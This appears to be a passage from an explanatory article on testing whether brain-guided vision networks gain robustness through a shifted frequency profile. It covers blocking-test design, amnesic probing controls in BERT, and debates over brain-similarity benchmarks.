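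Finally, the experiment needs many trained networks. Testing one network on thousands of photographs gives a precise score for that network, but doesn't show how much the score would change with other starting weights. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of most of their networks at each dose. The researcher should measure the frequency profile and robustness of every copy, then repeat the main comparisons with another architecture and another set of photographs.

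### The blocking test

All of this improves the test of whether the shift is sufficient. To find out whether guided networks need it, the researcher trains a network with neural guidance and prevents its frequency profile from moving. One way is to add a third term to the guidance loss:

L = L_class + α · L_neural + λ · Σ_b (p_b − p_b⁰)²

L_neural is the error in predicting brain activity, and α sets its weight. For each batch of photographs, the researcher computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image, takes its Fourier transform, and finds the share p_b of the power in each frequency band b. The target p_b⁰ is the unguided baseline's share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

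If the baseline has 20% of its power in the human channel and the guided network has 22%, that band adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the sum. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is 0.4, large enough to influence training. Halving the gradient everywhere would leave all the shares unchanged, so the penalty doesn't directly reward or punish a smooth loss surface. Using the gradient also avoids running a full attack at every training step. Critical band masking can then show whether the network's use of frequencies stayed at the baseline or the penalty changed only the gradient.

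The four kinds of network fit into a two-by-two table. These robustness scores are invented:

| | Baseline frequency profile | Shifted frequency profile |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 20 | 21 |
| Guidance | 29 | 30 |

The ordinary guided network scores 30, which is 10 points more than the baseline. Steering alone adds 1 point. Holding the guided network's profile at the baseline lowers its score by 1 point, so 9 of the 10 points do not depend on the shift in profile. In this case the frequency preference would be a real but minor cause of robustness, and mostly a by-product of guidance.

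Now suppose that the guided network with the blocked profile scores 22 instead of 29, and the other three scores stay the same. Guidance without the shift then adds only 2 points and the shift without guidance adds 1, but together they add 10. The remaining 7 points require both:

(30 − 22) − (21 − 20) = 7

Blocking the shift now removes 8 of the 10 points, so most of the guided network's robustness depends on its frequency preference. A steering experiment would give the same result in both cases, because they differ only in the blocked network's score, which steering doesn't measure. A blocked network could also score above 30, which would mean the shift makes guided networks less robust and guidance helps despite it.

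The number of networks determines how small an effect the test can detect. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/5), or about 0.63 points, with five networks per group. An 8-point loss would be unmistakable, but a 1-point loss could easily be chance. With 50 networks per group, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect a 1-point loss. Five networks per group may therefore be enough to show whether the shift is a major cause, but not whether it has any effect.

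### When blocking removes too much

A score of 22 could also arise because the penalty interferes with guidance itself, so that the network learns less from the brain data. Suppose frequency preference has no effect on robustness, but the penalty makes guidance only a fifth as effective. The blocked network would then gain 2 points instead of 10 and score 22, as it would if the gain depended on the shift.

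Researchers who study language models face the same problem when they use a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method to test this in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed the information from the activity of BERT, a language model, and checked whether the model still predicted words correctly.

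To remove a property, they found the direction w in the activity h that the probe relied on, and subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here w has length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer.

Information can be present in a network as a by-product, without contributing to the task. For example, a probe could detect from BERT's representations whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing the most common answer. But removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before and 94.2% after). Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much BERT's word predictions depended on the property.

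Removing information about the grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%, but the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activity. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control, accuracy fell to 12%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar. In another control, they gave the model the correct grammatical labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information.

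*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with more precise methods. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the target in two of three cases. A gentler method, which removes one direction per label, lowered accuracy from 94% to 79% for grammatical relations, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but much less than the fall to 7% suggested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists precise removal among the assumptions amnesic probing depends on.

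The blocking test needs similar controls. The most direct is to train guided networks without the frequency penalty, lowering α until they predict brain activity only as well as the blocked network does. If these weakly guided networks also score 22, weaker guidance can explain the whole loss. If they score 28, weaker guidance explains 2 of the 8 lost points, and the frequency constraint is the likely cause of the other 6.

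A placebo penalty can serve the same purpose as the random directions. It could be as strong as the frequency penalty but act on something unrelated to coarse and fine structure, such as the balance between horizontal and vertical gratings. If it lowers the guided network's score as much as the frequency penalty does, the drop comes from constraining the gradient in general.

The researcher can also try to restore what the penalty removed, as Elazar and colleagues did with the grammatical labels. After training, they give the blocked network a new target, the frequency profile of an ordinary guided network, and train it a little longer without brain data. If its robustness returns, the loss probably came from the missing frequency preference. If not, the penalty may have kept the network from learning other features it needed.

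There may be no network that can predict brain activity well while keeping the baseline profile. The useful features may lie mostly at low frequencies, so that a network cannot use them without shifting its profile. In that case, the test could not separate the frequency preference from the rest of guidance, at least in that architecture. But guidance changed the profiles only slightly in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so the penalty would have little change to prevent, and there is a reasonable chance that guidance would still work with the penalty in place.

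### What similarity scores can contribute

Some of these controls depend on knowing whether a blocked network is still brain-like. Several studies show that it can be misleading to judge this by how well the network predicts brain activity or how closely its representational geometry matches the brain's.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, compare the problem to a digital clock that predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in different ways. They object that most comparisons between networks and brains average over images that differ in shape, colour, texture and much else, so a high score doesn't reveal which features produced it. They prefer controlled experiments that change one image feature at a time.

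Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that a network can match the representational geometry of macaque IT while ignoring the objects in its images. They added a small patch to each photograph, in a position that indicated the object's category. Networks trained on these images learned to use only the patch, and their accuracy without it was close to chance. In one version, categories that produced similar responses in IT recordings had patches close together. The geometry of these networks matched that of IT as well as the geometry of networks trained normally on photographs did. The match was much poorer with other patch positions, or when the test images had no patches.

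A blocked network could likewise keep its similarity score by using different features from the guided network. To reduce this risk, the researcher can compare the networks on images that separate features which usually occur together, such as images of objects with similar outlines but different textures. Dujmović and colleagues call for more similarity studies that manipulate images in this way in a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024).

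Similarity scores can also be biased towards features that are easy to learn. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks trained to report two features, one harder than the other. Networks that had learned the same features should have had the most similar geometries, but the scores departed substantially from this pattern. The more recent *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard measures cannot show whether two networks share the same circuits or only produce indistinguishable overall outputs.

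The model with the best prediction score can also be the wrong one, because researchers usually adjust a network's output to fit the data. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, as variable as real people's, and fitted all 20 models to these. The model that generated the judgements should have predicted them best, but it came first less than half the time with 100,000 judgements and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

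The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP often identified as the best match for data that another model had generated. Allowing less adjustment made the right model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan studied behaviour, so their percentages may not apply to brain recordings. But the neural head of a guided network also adjusts to fit its target, so two networks could predict a brain region equally well using different features. The researcher should therefore compare blocked and guided networks on geometry as well as prediction, preferably with brain responses to photographs not used in training.

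Defenders of benchmarks think the critics go too far. In a published reply, Schrimpf and others object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models of human vision without offering an alternative. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that large networks let researchers study human cognition broadly while still paying attention to individual psychological findings. Ahlert and colleagues, who found that different measures of human-likeness agree only weakly, still recommend combining many of them, but warn that the method of combination matters. When they ordered models by their average rank across benchmarks, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with Brain-Score's own.

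The strongest argument for similarity scores is that they help researchers decide what to test. A blocking test with all its controls may need a hundred or more trained networks, so nobody can run one for every trait that distinguishes guided networks from ordinary ones. Computing a correlation across existing networks takes much less computation. Such correlations led to the experiments with the V1 front end and with the human channel. Both were worth running, although only the first produced a more robust network.
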